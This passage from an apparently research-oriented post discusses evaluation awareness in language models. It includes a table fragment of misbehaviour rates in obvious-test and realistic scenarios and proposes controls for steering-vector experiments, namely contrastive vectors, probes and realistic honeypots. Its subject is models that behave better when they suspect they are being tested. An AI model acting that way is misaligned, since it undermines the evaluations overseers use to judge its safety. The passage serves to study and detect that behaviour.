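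|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Realistic | 8% | 8% | 16% |

If the vector works by removing awareness, it should have little effect where there is little awareness to remove. If it weakens caution, it should increase misbehaviour in both versions. The audit should also test both versions with unrelated contrastive vectors that disturb the model's predictions as much as this one does.

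Anthropic's existing tests are only a rough substitute. Steering had no effect on the financial-crime prompts, where the model seldom mentioned a test, but those prompts may also have been less tempting. On research sabotage, the model mentioned a test every time, yet steering had a smaller effect than on the honeypots.

The researcher would need to confirm that the realistic versions reduce awareness. A probe could help if it also works on data unlike its training prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) tests its awareness vectors on such data. The unsteered column would then estimate the effect of awareness without any edit to activations. If steering on the obvious tests gave similar results, developers would have better grounds for using steering on scenarios they can't make realistic.
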